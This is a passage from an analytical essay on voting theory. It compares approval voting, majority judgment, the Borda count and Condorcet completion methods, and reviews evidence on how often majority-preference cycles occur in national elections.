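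These replies explain why the failure occurs and why it may do little practical harm, but they don't reconcile it with the idea of a mandate. If 5,164 people who had ranked only Palin had put Peltola first, Peltola would have had 80,963 first preferences to Begich's unchanged 53,810. Palin would have become a minor candidate, so her remaining voters' preferences between the other two would have counted. Begich's core support relative to Peltola would have risen from 53,810 to 87,859, although no voter had moved him up.

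## Views that measure majority support by approval, grades or points

First preferences and head-to-head results both come from voters' rankings of the candidates, which don't show how strongly voters feel. Some theorists therefore want voters to state which candidates they accept, or to give each one a grade. Others keep the rankings but convert them into points and add those up instead of looking for majorities.

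### Majority as consent

Mahendra Prasad argues in *A Re-Interpretation of the Normative Foundations of Majority Rule* (2019) that majority rule can mean the consent of the majority, an idea he finds in Locke and Rousseau. Voters could express consent through approval voting, in which they approve as many candidates as they like and the candidate with the most approvals wins.

Suppose everyone in the 40-35-25 election approves their first preference and nobody approves their third. The winner then depends on which voters also approve their second preference.

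| Who approves their second preference | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40 | 35 | 25 | A |
| Only C's voters | 40 | 60 | 25 | B |
| Only A's voters | 40 | 35 | 65 | C |
| Everybody | 40 | 60 | 100 | C |

In the first case A wins without the consent of a majority, and in the last case B and C each have a majority's consent. Approval voting elects the candidate who has the consent of the most voters, who may be fewer than half of the electorate.

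Prasad mainly claims that the four standard arguments for majority rule between two candidates extend to consent without producing cycles. Two of the extensions are straightforward. If voters count as self-determined when they approve of the winner, approval voting maximises the number of self-determined voters. Approval voting also gives someone who doesn't yet know which voter they will be the best chance of approving of the winner, which is the idea behind the Rae-Taylor theorem. Both arguments treat consent as all or nothing, so a voter who barely tolerates the winner counts as much as one who is delighted.

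The extension of May's theorem needs a stronger assumption. Prasad shows that, among voting systems that fit Arrow's framework, a version of approval voting satisfies May's conditions and independence on the widest range of preferences. This version assumes that the ballot fully describes the voter's preferences, so the voter likes all the approved candidates equally and likes the others less, with no preference among them.

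If voters sort candidates into just two classes, pairwise majority rule has no cycles, and neither does approval voting. Maniquet and Mongin (2014) point out in *Approval voting and Arrow's impossibility theorem* that the two rules then give the same collective preference. A voter who approves both X and Y, or neither, doesn't care which of them wins, so X's head-to-head margin over Y equals X's approvals minus Y's. These margins can't form a cycle because a candidate who beats another always has more approvals. The assumption about voters is what rules out cycles, so their absence is no reason to prefer approval voting to head-to-head majorities. If voters actually have full rankings, approval ballots hide any cycle without removing it.

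Approval voting can also elect a candidate whom a majority ranks below the other when only two candidates stand. Suppose that 60 voters prefer X to Y and 40 prefer Y to X. If all voters approve their favorite, 30 of X's supporters also approve Y, and none of Y's supporters approve X, Y wins by 70 approvals to 60. X's supporters could have elected X by approving only X, which gives them a reason to hide that they also accept Y.

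Prasad had set out the extension of the jury theorem in an earlier paper, and in *When Does Approval Voting Make the "Right Choices"?*, Brams and Kilgour (2011) worked out when it holds. In their model, each proposal has a probability *p* of being right, and voters approve the proposals they judge to be right. If voters judge correctly with average probability *q*, the expected share of approvals is 1 − *q* + *p*(2*q* − 1). When *q* is above one half, this share rises with *p*, so the proposal most likely to be right has the highest expected share.

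The result requires *q*, the probability that a voter judges a proposal correctly, to be the same for every proposal. Brams and Kilgour give a case in which one proposal is right with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.7, but voters judge the first correctly only 55 per cent of the time and the second 75 per cent of the time. On average, 53 per cent of voters would approve the first and 60 per cent the second, even though the first is more likely to be right. This is a serious limitation in elections, because voters usually know some candidates much better than others.

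Critics often object that approval voting fails the majority criterion, since a candidate whom 55 of 100 voters rank first can lose to one whom 70 approve. The Center for Election Science's *Majority Criterion* argues that the criterion itself is flawed. In its example, 35 per cent of voters rank the candidates X, Y, Z; 33 per cent rank them Y, Z, X; and 32 per cent rank them Z, X, Y. These rankings form a cycle. If X wins and Y then withdraws, Z has 65 per cent of first preferences and the criterion requires Z to win, although nobody has changed their mind.

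This is the familiar conflict between majority rule and independence in a cycle, and it doesn't settle which of them should be given up. Approval voting avoids the conflict only if voters keep the same approvals after Y leaves. Voters who had approved both X and Z would then have no influence on the result, so they might well withdraw their approval from one of them. If every voter approved only the candidate they preferred of the two, Z would win under approval voting too.

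Consent is a form of majority support when more than half of voters accept a candidate. It differs from majority rule between two candidates, which selects the one more people would choose.

### Majority as a grade

In *Judge*, Balinski and Laraki propose that voters grade candidates instead of comparing them. Under their method, majority judgment, each voter gives every candidate a grade in words, such as Excellent, Good, Fair or Poor. A candidate's majority grade is the median, the middle grade when all of the candidate's grades are ordered from best to worst. The candidate with the best majority grade wins.

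Here is one set of grades that fits the rankings in the 40-35-25 election.

| Number of voters | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Excellent | Poor | Good |
| 35 | Poor | Excellent | Fair |
| 25 | Poor | Fair | Excellent |
| Majority grade | Poor | Fair | Good |

C wins with a majority grade of Good. Of the 100 voters, 65 grade C Good or better and 75 grade C Good or worse, so one majority would oppose lowering the grade and another would oppose raising it. Different grades that fit the same rankings can change the winner. If A's and B's voters all graded C Poor and their third preference even lower, C's majority grade would fall to Poor and B would win with Fair.

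Candidates in a large election often share a majority grade. To rank them, the method counts how many voters graded each candidate above that grade and how many graded each below it. The largest of these groups determines the order. In a French poll before the 2012 presidential election, François Hollande and François Bayrou both had a majority grade of Good. Hollande had 45.05 per cent of his grades above Good and 43.28 per cent below it, while Bayrou had 34.06 per cent above and 40.71 per cent below. The largest group was the people who rated Hollande above Good, so he finished ahead.

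Majority judgment can disagree with majority rule even when there are only two candidates. Balinski and Laraki consider this an advantage. An example with three voters is enough to illustrate their reason.

| Voter | Grade for A | Grade for B |
|---|---|---|
| First | Very Good | Excellent |
| Second | Fair | Good |
| Third | Outstanding | Poor |

Two of the three voters prefer B, but majority judgment elects A, whose best, middle and worst grades are each higher than B's. Balinski and Laraki (2020), in *Majority Judgment vs. Approval Voting*, call a majority's preference for the lower-graded candidate the domination paradox, and conclude that majority rule may well choose wrongly between two candidates.

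The argument revives an objection that the political scientist Robert Dahl raised in 1956, that majority rule ignores how strongly voters hold their preferences. In the example, two voters prefer B by one grade and the third prefers A by several. Calling B's victory a mistake assumes that words such as "Good" mean the same to every voter. If the second voter is a harsh grader, A may not be superior after all, but two of the three voters still prefer B.

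Balinski and Laraki's evidence that the paradox matters in practice is also indirect. Hollande's grades in the 2012 poll dominated Nicolas Sarkozy's, but the same totals for each grade could have come from an electorate in which Sarkozy beat Hollande by about 60 per cent to 26, with the rest rejecting both. However, this is only one way of pairing the two candidates' grades, and Hollande won the real election.

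They also call two candidates polarized if no voter grades both of them higher than another voter does. For such a pair, majority judgment and majority rule choose the same winner, apart from ties. Majority judgment is the only method based on grades that does this and also meets May-style conditions, independence and a ban on cycles, provided that the scale has enough grades to express every preference. As with approval voting, independence holds only if voters don't change their grades when a candidate enters or leaves.

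Felsenthal and Machover replied in *The Majority Judgement voting procedure* (2008) that the method remains open to strategic voting and can go against the wishes of a huge majority. Laslier gives an extreme example of the second problem in *The strange "Majority Judgment"* (2018), using marks out of 20.

| Number of voters | Mark for A | Mark for B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 11 |
| 50 | 9 | 0 |
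| 1 | 9 | 10 |

A's median grade is 9 and B's is 10, so B wins, although 100 of the 101 voters prefer A by nine marks each. Strength of preference can't justify this result, because the only voter who prefers B does so by one mark. The ballots record how strongly people feel, but the median discards most of that information. A shorter scale would reduce the problem. With only three grades, everyone who prefers A must give A at least the middle grade and B at most the middle grade. If more than half prefer A, then A's median can't be lower than B's, and A can lose only on the tie-break.

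Laslier describes majority judgment as finding the half of the electorate that is easiest to satisfy. It elects the candidate who gets the highest grade from the least satisfied member of that half and ignores everyone else. In his example, voters are placed on a line from 0 on the left to 1 on the right, with 49 per cent spread evenly over the left half and 51 per cent over the right half. There is a candidate at every point, and voters give higher grades to closer candidates. The Condorcet winner is at about 0.51, next to the centre. Majority judgment elects a candidate at about 0.75, in the middle of the right half, because half the electorate lies within about 0.25 of that point.

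New voters can also make their favorite candidate lose. In another of Laslier's examples, nine friends grade two restaurants, and the first has the better median. Two more friends arrive, and both grade the first restaurant Excellent and the second Very Good. Their grades lift the second restaurant's median above the first's, so the group chooses the second. Balinski and Laraki answer that this is practically impossible in a real election and that it can't happen with three grades.

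Their defence has some force on strategy. A voter who already grades B above B's median and A below A's median can't move either median by exaggerating. Laslier objects that when two leading candidates share a median, voters can gain from the tie-break by raising one above that grade and lowering the other below it.

Majority judgment uses majorities to settle each candidate's grade, so that grade can reasonably be called a majority's verdict. But when the method chooses between two candidates, it can elect the one whom 100 of 101 voters like less. That makes it an alternative to majority rule, and its supporters would do better to defend it as one.

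### Points instead of majorities

The Borda count has a similar difficulty with majorities, although it uses rankings. Suppose three voters rank the candidates A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. If a first place is worth two points, a second place one point and a third place none, A gets 3 × 2 = 6 points, B gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 and C gets 2. B wins, even though three of the five voters rank A first.

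A candidate's points on this scale equal the votes they would get across all their head-to-head contests. B gets two votes against A and five against C, while A gets three against each. The Borda count therefore lets B's larger win over C outweigh B's defeat by A.

The mathematician Donald Saari defends this result by arguing that two kinds of ballot groups are ties, so removing either should not change the outcome. One is a pair of opposite rankings, such as A, B, C and C, B, A. The other is a set of three rankings, such as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, in which each candidate comes first, second and third once.

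The science writer Dana Mackenzie reported in 2000 that everyone Saari had asked agreed a set of the second kind should produce a tie. According to the article, quoted in *Prof. Donald G. Saari and his (sometimes wrong or wrongheaded) statements*, only the Borda count respects both kinds of tie.

These principles are enough to elect B in the five-voter example. Suppose we add two voters who rank the candidates C, A, B and two who rank them B, A, C. These rankings are opposites, so adding them should not change the result. The nine ballots now include two complete sets of A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Removing those six ballots leaves one voter who ranks A, B, C and two who rank B, A, C, so B has a majority of first preferences.

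Risse (2005) replies in *Why the Count de Borda Cannot Beat the Marquis de Condorcet* that the sets of three are not neutral between the two candidates in a pair. In each set, two voters prefer A to B and only one prefers B to A. Removing two sets therefore takes four votes from A's side and two from B's, which is how A's majority disappears. Removing two opposite rankings always takes one vote from each side. Someone who thinks an election should measure support for candidates across all positions will accept both kinds of removal, while someone who cares about head-to-head support will accept only the removal of opposite rankings.

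Saari also argues that pairwise counts discard the information that voters have consistent rankings. Three voters who rank the candidates ABC, BCA and CAB produce the same head-to-head totals as two voters with opposite rankings plus one who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Risse accepts this as an objection to simply joining pairwise results into a ranking, but not to choosing the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise votes. Both that method and the Borda count assume that voters have rankings, so neither needs to allow for a voter with inconsistent preferences.

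### Reading intensity from a ranking

Maskin (2024) also defends the Borda count, in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, although his work with Dasgupta supports pairwise majority rule. He argues that Arrow's independence condition is too strict because it prevents a rule from responding to how strongly voters feel. In his example, 45 per cent of voters rank the candidates X, Z, Y and 55 per cent rank them Y, X, Z. If the places are worth three, two and one points, X beats Y by 245 points to 210 per 100 voters. If the first group ranked them X, Y, Z instead, Y would win by 255 to 245.

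Maskin reasons that a voter who ranks Z between X and Y probably sees a larger gap between X and Y than a voter who ranks Z elsewhere. He proves that this holds on average if an observer has no information that distinguishes the candidates in advance. He then relaxes independence so that the choice between X and Y can depend on how many candidates each voter ranks between them. Only the Borda count satisfies this weaker condition together with May's conditions, continuity and a mild requirement that groups with identical results should not produce a different winner when combined.

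The relaxed condition alone permits other rules, and Gendler (2024) studies some of them in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*. Maskin's proof assumes a continuous mass of voters, but Barokas and Nitzan (2025) extended the result to finite electorates in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* by adding a condition that limits how much a small change in preferences can matter.

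Maskin's example also shows why a candidate's position on a ballot is risky evidence of how strongly the voter feels. Every voter ranks Z immediately below X, so Z might be a weaker candidate from the same party. Without Z, Y wins by 55 to 45. If X's party also nominates Z, its supporters' ballots have an extra candidate between X and Y, and X wins even if nobody feels more strongly than before.

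The philosopher Michael Dummett, whom Risse quotes, answered this kind of complaint by saying that the Borda count measures strength of preference only roughly and becomes less crude as the number of options grows. It should therefore be no surprise that new options change the result. This answer may satisfy a committee choosing among options it didn't design, but it is less reassuring in an election where parties choose how many candidates to nominate.

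### Are the arguments for majority rule strong enough?

Defenders of majority rule can't assume that a candidate ranked first by more than half of voters must win, because that is the point in dispute. In *On the Philosophy of Group Decision Methods I*, Risse (2008) argues that people often adopt majority rule by default and that the standard arguments for it have systematic weaknesses.

A weakness of this kind of argument is that supporters of rival rules can often use it too. If majority rule is good because it maximises the number of people who get their way, supporters of pairwise voting can say that their method maximises agreement with voters' judgments about pairs, and supporters of the Borda count can say that theirs maximises support for the winner across all positions. Risse thinks any reasonable rule maximises something. The jury theorem can also support different rules, since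 the ranking most likely to be correct need not begin with the candidate most likely to be best.

Risse concludes that several methods can be reasonable in the same election, a view he had defended against Saari in *Democracy and Social Choice* (2003). Some losing candidates would have won under an equally defensible rule. He also warns against rejecting a rule because of one surprising result, or because it fails a condition that only its opponents find compelling. On this view, B's win in the five-voter election isn't enough to reject the Borda count unless the reasons for counting points also fail.

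Yet Risse argues that majority rule with more than two candidates means choosing the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise votes, so he doesn't count every reasonable rule as a form of majority rule. In the five-voter election, that ranking is A, B, C, which agrees with 11 of the 15 pairwise votes, while the best ranking with B first agrees with 10. A supporter of the Borda count may still have good reasons to elect B, but can't justify the choice by claiming that a majority chose B.

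## Whether cycles undermine pairwise majority rule

The arguments for electing a Condorcet winner don't determine who should win an election that has none. Foley and Maskin give an example, shown here with 100 voters.

| Number of voters | First preference | Second preference | Third preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | X | Y | Z |
| 34 | Y | Z | X |
| 31 | Z | X | Y |

X beats Y by 66 to 34, Y beats Z by 69 to 31, and Z beats X by 65 to 35. Social choice theorists call a cycle like this the Condorcet paradox. If X wins, 65 voters would rather have Z. If Y wins, 66 would rather have X, and if Z wins, 69 would rather have Y.

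### Riker's conclusion

The American political scientist William Riker thought that cycles made the idea of a majority will untenable. In a 1982 passage quoted in *The Condorcet set* (Nehring, Pivato and Puppe, 2014), he called majority rule without a Condorcet winner "theoretically confused and practically inadequate".

His case is strongest when it starts from the pairwise view's objection to overriding a majority, because in a cycle that objection applies to every possible winner.

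If majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, something other than majority preference must decide the winner. Suppose an assembly votes on two of the candidates and matches the winner against the third. If it starts with X and Y, X wins and then loses to Z. Likewise, X is the final winner if it starts with Y and Z, and Y is if it starts with Z and X. The candidate who enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order of voting chooses the winner, even though a majority decides each vote.

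The majorities can also be much larger. Ingham (2013), in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, points out that when there are at least as many options as voters, all voters but one may prefer some other option to the one chosen. With five voters and five candidates, for example, four voters may prefer the same other candidate to the winner, whoever wins.

Ingham also describes a dilemma for any government that tries to respond to its citizens' preferences, including when there is no Condorcet winner. Such a government must sometimes treat citizens unequally, choose a policy that everyone likes less than another, or switch from one policy to a second after support for the first over the second has grown.

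Riker concluded that the "will of the majority" often refers to nothing, so a demand that governments obey it is empty. The economist Joseph Schumpeter had earlier attacked the idea of a popular will by arguing that people's political opinions are vague and incoherent. Riker's argument doesn't need that assumption, since it applies even if all 100 voters in the example are well informed and certain of their views.

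### A criterion with a condition

The simplest reply is that the Condorcet criterion applies only when there is a Condorcet winner, so a cycle that leaves no such winner can't contradict it. The majority criterion is also conditional, and it applies to fewer elections. It doesn't pick a winner in the 40-35-25 election, but people don't generally consider it incoherent for that reason.

This reply defends the criterion but not every argument for it. If it is always wrong to elect one candidate when a majority prefers a specific other candidate, every result in a cycle is wrong. Supporters of the pairwise view need a weaker principle, that a rule shouldn't override such a majority when it could elect someone without doing so. That principle still counts against electing A or B in the 40-35-25 election, because C could have been elected without overriding such a majority.

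Majority rule between two candidates also doesn't choose a winner when the votes are equal, but few people think that ties make it meaningless. A cycle is more troubling than a tie, because one changed vote breaks a tie and neither tied candidate faces an opposing majority. In Foley and Maskin's example of a cycle, at least 16 voters would have to change their minds to create a Condorcet winner.

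### Which winners still have a majority behind them

Nehring and colleagues offer a reply that also covers cycles. They treat each comparison between two candidates as a yes-or-no question, and each possible ranking as a consistent set of answers to all of the questions. One ranking is more representative than another if its answers have at least as many supporters on every question and more on at least one. A ranking is "Condorcet admissible" if no other ranking is more representative.

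The table applies this to the example. The last column adds up the voters who agree with each of a ranking's three comparisons.

| Ranking | Majorities it follows | Agreeing pairwise votes |
|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | X over Y, Y over Z | 170 |
| Y, Z, X | Y over Z, Z over X | 168 |
| Z, X, Y | Z over X, X over Y | 162 |
| Y, X, Z | Y over Z | 138 |
| X, Z, Y | X over Y | 132 |
| Z, Y, X | Z over X | 130 |

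The ranking Y, X, Z isn't admissible because it differs from X, Y, Z only in the order of X and Y, and 66 voters prefer X to Y. Similar comparisons rule out X, Z, Y and Z, Y, X. Each of the remaining three rankings goes against one majority, but following that majority would mean going against another.

Nehring and colleagues use this to rebut the charge that majority rule is theoretically confused. The majorities rule out some rankings, even though they leave more than one. Nehring and colleagues leave open whether majority rule is also practically inadequate. In this example, each admissible ranking puts a different candidate first, so the test doesn't help to choose a winner.

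Pairwise majority rule can still narrow the choice when some candidates are outside the cycle. The top cycle, also called the Smith set, is the smallest group of candidates whose members all beat everyone outside the group. If there is a Condorcet winner, that candidate is the only member. Nehring and colleagues observe that the top cycle consists of exactly the candidates who come first in at least one admissible ranking.

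Suppose W joins the election, 48 voters rank W first and 52 rank W last, and nobody changes how they order X, Y and Z. W loses to each of the others by 52 to 48, so the top cycle is still X, Y and Z. Electing W would be hard to defend as majority rule, because 52 voters prefer each of the others to W.

Membership of the top cycle is a weak qualification for winning, though. Suppose that V joins the original three instead, and every voter ranks V immediately below Y. V beats Z by 69 to 31, Z beats X, X beats Y, and Y beats V by 100 to 0. V is therefore in the top cycle, although all 100 voters prefer Y to V. A sensible rule needs a criterion beyond top-cycle membership to exclude V.

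### Completion methods

A completion method elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and uses another rule if there isn't. Foley and Maskin describe several, including minimax. Black's method elects the candidate with the most Borda points. Baldwin's method, which Foley and Maskin have also called total vote runoff, removes the candidate with the fewest Borda points and repeats this until one of the remaining candidates beats all the others.

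Minimax elects X, whose worst defeat in the example is by 30 votes, compared with 32 for Y and 38 for Z. Black's method elects Y, who has 203 Borda points on the three-two-one scale, compared with 201 for X and 196 for Z. Baldwin's method removes Z, who has the fewest points, and then elects X, who beats Y by 66 to 34.

Small changes in voters' rankings can affect which methods agree. Suppose two of the 35 voters who ranked X first move Y above X. The cycle remains, but X's margin over Y falls to 28 votes.

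| Method | Winner in the original example | Winner after two voters switch |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax | X | Y |
| Black's | Y | Y |
| Baldwin's | X | X |

Under another method, ranked pairs, officials accept pairwise majorities from largest to smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle with those already accepted. *Conquering the Multiverse* (Malanowski, 2024) studies a newer method, River, under which officials also skip any majority whose loser has already lost in an accepted one. Both methods elect X in the original example, because officials accept Y's win over Z and X's win over Y but skip Z's win over X.

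Nehring and colleagues give a reason to prefer the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise votes, which here is X, Y, Z. One family of rules counts the pairs on which a proposed ranking differs from each voter's ranking, raises each count to some fixed power, and chooses the ranking with the smallest total. The only rule in this family that always follows the pairwise majorities when they are consistent leaves the counts unchanged, and it picks the ranking with the most agreement. Risse's account of majority rule leads to the same choice.

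The fourth candidate, W, reveals serious flaws in some completion methods. W's worst defeat is by only four votes, so minimax elects W, even though 52 of the 100 voters rank W last. This violates the mutual majority criterion. Holliday and Pacuit's argument for minimax covered only three-candidate elections, so it doesn't justify this result. Black's method still elects Y, but it would elect W if every voter ranked a fifth candidate immediately below W.

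Baldwin's method can't elect anyone outside the top cycle. It removes one candidate at a time, and if only one member of the top cycle is left, that member beats everyone remaining head-to-head and wins. In *Four Condorcet-Hare Hybrid Methods for Single-Winner Elections*, Green-Armytage examines four methods that combine pairwise comparisons with the eliminations of instant runoff. All four elect a member of the top cycle, and he finds them relatively hard to manipulate.

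Manipulation matters because voters may create some cycles by misreporting their preferences. *Election Methods and Strategic Voting* (Maskin and Robinette 2024) describes a hypothetical American election in which voters have these true preferences.

| Percentage of voters | First preference | Second preference | Third preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | Sanders | Bloomberg | Trump |
| 20 | Bloomberg | Sanders | Trump |
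| 5 | Bloomberg | Trump | Sanders |
| 29 | Trump | Bloomberg | Sanders |

Bloomberg is the Condorcet winner when voters rank the candidates sincerely. But if Sanders's supporters falsely rank Trump second, the majorities form a cycle: Trump beats Bloomberg by 75 to 25, Bloomberg beats Sanders by 54 to 46, and Sanders beats Trump by 66 to 34. Sanders then wins under minimax, Black's method and Baldwin's method, so his supporters benefit from their false rankings.

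Maskin and Robinette's solution is to give each candidate a diversity score, which is the number of different rankings voters submit with that candidate first. In the version Foley and Maskin describe, a ranking counts only if at least 4 per cent of voters submit it. When there is no Condorcet winner, officials remove the candidate with the lowest score. If candidates tie for the lowest score, officials remove the one with the fewest first preferences. They continue until one of the remaining candidates beats each of the others.

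When candidates stand on a line, supporters of the middle candidate tend to disagree about their second choice, while supporters of the outer candidates mostly put the middle candidate second. Here Bloomberg has a score of 2, and the other two have 1 each. Trump has fewer first preferences than Sanders, so officials remove Trump. Bloomberg then beats Sanders, and Sanders's supporters have gained nothing.

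Maskin and Robinette prove that, under three conditions, no group can gain by voting dishonestly. Voters' true rankings must be single-peaked, each possible single-peaked ranking must have some supporters, and everyone in the group must submit the same false ranking. The result still holds if a few voters' rankings aren't single-peaked.

The last condition is important. Suppose the Sanders supporters, who are 46 of every 100 voters, split their votes. Ten vote honestly, 26 rank the candidates Sanders, Trump, Bloomberg, and ten rank them Trump, Sanders, Bloomberg. All three candidates then have a score of 2. Bloomberg has the fewest first preferences and is removed, and Sanders beats Trump by 56 to 44. Maskin and Robinette think such coordination would be difficult and risky, which seems right for a large electorate.

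The method also depends on the cutoff. If only 3 per cent of voters ranked Bloomberg first and Trump second, and 22 per cent ranked Bloomberg first and Sanders second, Bloomberg's score would fall to 1. The simpler trick, in which all of Sanders's supporters rank Trump second, would then work.

The diversity score is a way to recover a Condorcet winner whom dishonest votes have hidden, and it does little to resolve a genuine cycle. In Foley and Maskin's example, each candidate comes first in only one ranking, so all the scores are equal. Z is then removed on the basis of first preferences, and X wins.

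Foley and Maskin think that because cycles are rare, it doesn't matter much which completion method is used to pick a winner when one occurs, except perhaps for its effect on strategic voting. If everyone knew the method beforehand, its result can be a fair reason for electing one of the candidates in the cycle, but a majority will still prefer some other candidate to the winner.

### What majorities can still control

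Riker thought that democracy requires only that voters be able to remove officials from office. Ingham argues that this view gets the implications of cycles backwards. He imagines a country where anyone may run for office but only members of a privileged class do, and they all favour the same policies. The country is democratic by Riker's definition because voters can remove an official, even though the replacement will govern in the same way.

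Explaining what is wrong with it requires the claim that officials should respond to what citizens want, which is the kind of claim Riker hoped to avoid. Direct democracy has less difficulty here. If a policy needs the consent of most members of an assembly, any majority can block it by voting against it, whether or not preferences form a cycle. The members control policy through their votes, and nobody needs to identify a single will behind those votes.

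Ingham later extended the idea of control to elected governments. *Social Choice and Popular Control* (Ingham 2016) uses a model in which officials only redistribute resources, and shows how majorities can exercise control even though every policy has an alternative that some majority prefers. Ingham's *Rule by Multiple Majorities* argues that several overlapping majorities can have control at the same time.

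In Foley and Maskin's example, under any rule that meets the majority criterion, the 65 voters who prefer Z to X could elect Z by all ranking Z first. Similarly, the 66 who prefer X to Y could elect X, and the 69 who prefer Y to Z could elect Y. Each majority can replace a result it dislikes if the other voters don't respond.

Majorities can't all succeed in using these powers in the same election, and using them would require many voters to abandon their favourite. Majorities can therefore have control even when there is no single majority will, but this idea of control doesn't identify who should win when everyone votes honestly.

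### Cycles as protection for minorities

Some theorists, including McGann in *The Logic of Democracy*, think that cycles make majority rule better. A legislature that must divide a budget of 100 between three districts of equal size illustrates the idea.

| Proposal | District 1 | District 2 | District 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Q | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| R | 0 | 40 | 60 |

If each district wants as much money as possible, Districts 1 and 3 prefer Q to P, Districts 2 and 3 prefer R to Q, and Districts 1 and 2 prefer P to R. District 3 gets nothing under P, but it can form a new majority with District 1 by proposing Q, which gives both of them more. Whichever district is left out can do the same, so no district has to be a permanent loser.

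Miller also questions treating "the majority" and "the minority" as fixed groups, since different issues are likely to have different majorities. He suggests that this may make majority rule less of a problem as an institution, because the same people don't always win.

This is a good answer to the fear of a permanent majority, but it depends on voters being able to form new coalitions. In Hyland's community, the Reds and Blues always vote as blocks, so there are no cycles and the smaller group always loses. Minorities therefore have the least protection in communities divided like this one, where they need it most.

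The argument also fits legislatures better than elections. A legislature can revisit the budget next year, or even next week. If X wins a four-year term, the 65 voters who prefer Z have to wait, and they may never face the same three candidates again. The chance of forming a new majority later is some consolation, but it doesn't justify electing X.

### How often cycles occur

*On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on national elections. It uses surveys taken after 212 parliamentary and 41 presidential elections in 59 countries between 1996 and 2021. More than 424,000 respondents rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like.

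Barbaro and Kurella turned these ratings into rankings, treating equal ratings as indifference and placing unrated options last. They then compared every pair of options and found a Condorcet winner in every parliamentary election and in every presidential election except Peru's in 2011.

A survey covers only a sample of voters, so Barbaro and Kurella drew 10,000 new samples from each election's respondents. In 198 of the 212 parliamentary elections and 34 of the 41 presidential ones, no sample produced a cycle. Peru's presidential election produced a consistent order in 73.9 per cent of its samples. When Barbaro and Kurella weighted the respondents to correct for groups under-represented in the survey, the cycle in Peru disappeared, and Alejandro Toledo was the Condorcet winner in 96.7 per cent of samples.

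They also added small random amounts to the ratings to allow for errors and to break ties. Only four elections had cycles in more than 5 per cent of these trials. The treatment of missing ratings made little difference, but weighting the respondents raised the share of samples with a cycle to 11.4 per cent in Croatia's 2007 election.

Cycles were rare even where the contests were close. In the 2017 Dutch election, 342 of 938 respondents preferred the liberal party D66 to the conservative VVD, and 327 the reverse. The VVD beat GreenLeft by 376 to 368. Reversing both results would have created a cycle, but only 50 respondents ranked GreenLeft first, the VVD second and D66 last, the ranking that would help to reverse both. Most other changes that weakened one majority would have left the other unchanged or strengthened it.

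Respondents gave lower ratings to parties further from them on the left-right scale, and few ranked the middle party last. Rankings can prevent cycles without being perfectly single-peaked, as long as enough of them are close to it.

The study treats each country as a single district, so it can't detect cycles among local candidates. It leaves out most American presidential elections because the surveys covered only two candidates. It relies on ratings given after the election, which may differ from the rankings people would put on a ballot. Because many respondents rated parties equally, a pairwise majority in the study can be well short of half the sample. D66's majority, for example, was 342 out of 938.

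Other research mostly agrees that cycles are rare. Reviewing earlier studies, Barbaro and Kurella found only two national elections that probably had a cycle, in Denmark in 1994 and the United States in 2016. Counts of ranked ballots in American and Australian elections also showed very few. Desai and Kalandrakis found at least one weak Condorcet winner, a party that no rival beat, in each of 196 parliamentary elections, although most had no strict Condorcet winner. A government led by a weak Condorcet winner wouldn't have gone against a pairwise majority for another party.

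### Whether rarity answers the objection

Riker's claim about elections without a Condorcet winner is conditional, so it could be true even if there were no such elections. His broader claim, that talk of what the majority wants is often meaningless, depends on how often cycles occur. The surveys are good evidence against this broader claim for national elections with a modest number of parties or candidates.

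Choices about policy may be different. The political theorist Gerry Mackie argued that cycles are rare in politics generally, partly on the evidence of laboratory experiments in which groups reached stable decisions even when theory seemed to predict endless change. Ingham replies that Mackie confused cycles in majority preferences with cycles in the decisions a group makes. A group may keep one policy while a majority prefers another, so stable decisions don't show that there was a Condorcet winner.

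Ingham adds that a Condorcet winner is unlikely when options differ in several ways, as budgets and combinations of taxes do. If everyone has an ideal budget and prefers compromises that move towards it, the middle voter's ideal is a Condorcet winner when there is one quantity to choose, such as a tax rate. With two or more quantities, there is almost never a Condorcet winner, and where one exists, a tiny change in preferences can remove it. The more ways options differ, the easier it is to find a trade that some majority prefers.

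This reasoning doesn't carry over simply to elections. Barbaro and Kurella found that two or three underlying dimensions were enough to describe voters' ratings in 83 per cent of the elections they studied, yet cycles hardly ever appeared. One likely reason is that voters chose from a few parties, whereas a legislature can adjust a budget in countless ways until it finds a change that a majority supports.

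Another hope is that discussion will prevent cycles by helping people agree on what they disagree about. Ingham accepts that discussion brought people's preferences closer to single-peaked in one experiment. But their preferences already had a Condorcet winner before the discussion, so the experiment couldn't show that discussion removes a cycle. Agreeing that a dispute has two dimensions doesn't prevent cycles either, because they can arise whenever there is more than one dimension.

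Even in elections, the surveys measure what voters say they like, under rules that mostly give them no reason to create a cycle. A Condorcet method could give them a reason, as it does for Sanders's supporters in Maskin and Robinette's example. If many voters acted on it, cycles would be more common on ballots than in surveys, and the choice of completion method would matter more than one would expect from the surveys.

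## Whether one voting rule can satisfy all the senses

The choice of completion method affects who wins in a cycle and whether a Condorcet method can satisfy people who understand majority rule in other ways. A single rule can meet the majority, mutual majority and Condorcet criteria in every election, but no rule that meets the Condorcet criterion can guarantee the winner even a very small mandate.

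### Absolute and pairwise majorities

Every Condorcet method meets the majority criterion, so someone who cares only about absolute majorities of first preferences can accept any of them.

The mutual majority criterion is more demanding. When W was added to the candidates in Foley and Maskin's cycle of X, Y and Z, minimax violated this criterion by electing W, although 52 of the 100 voters ranked the other three above W. The Condorcet criterion permits this result because there is no Condorcet winner.

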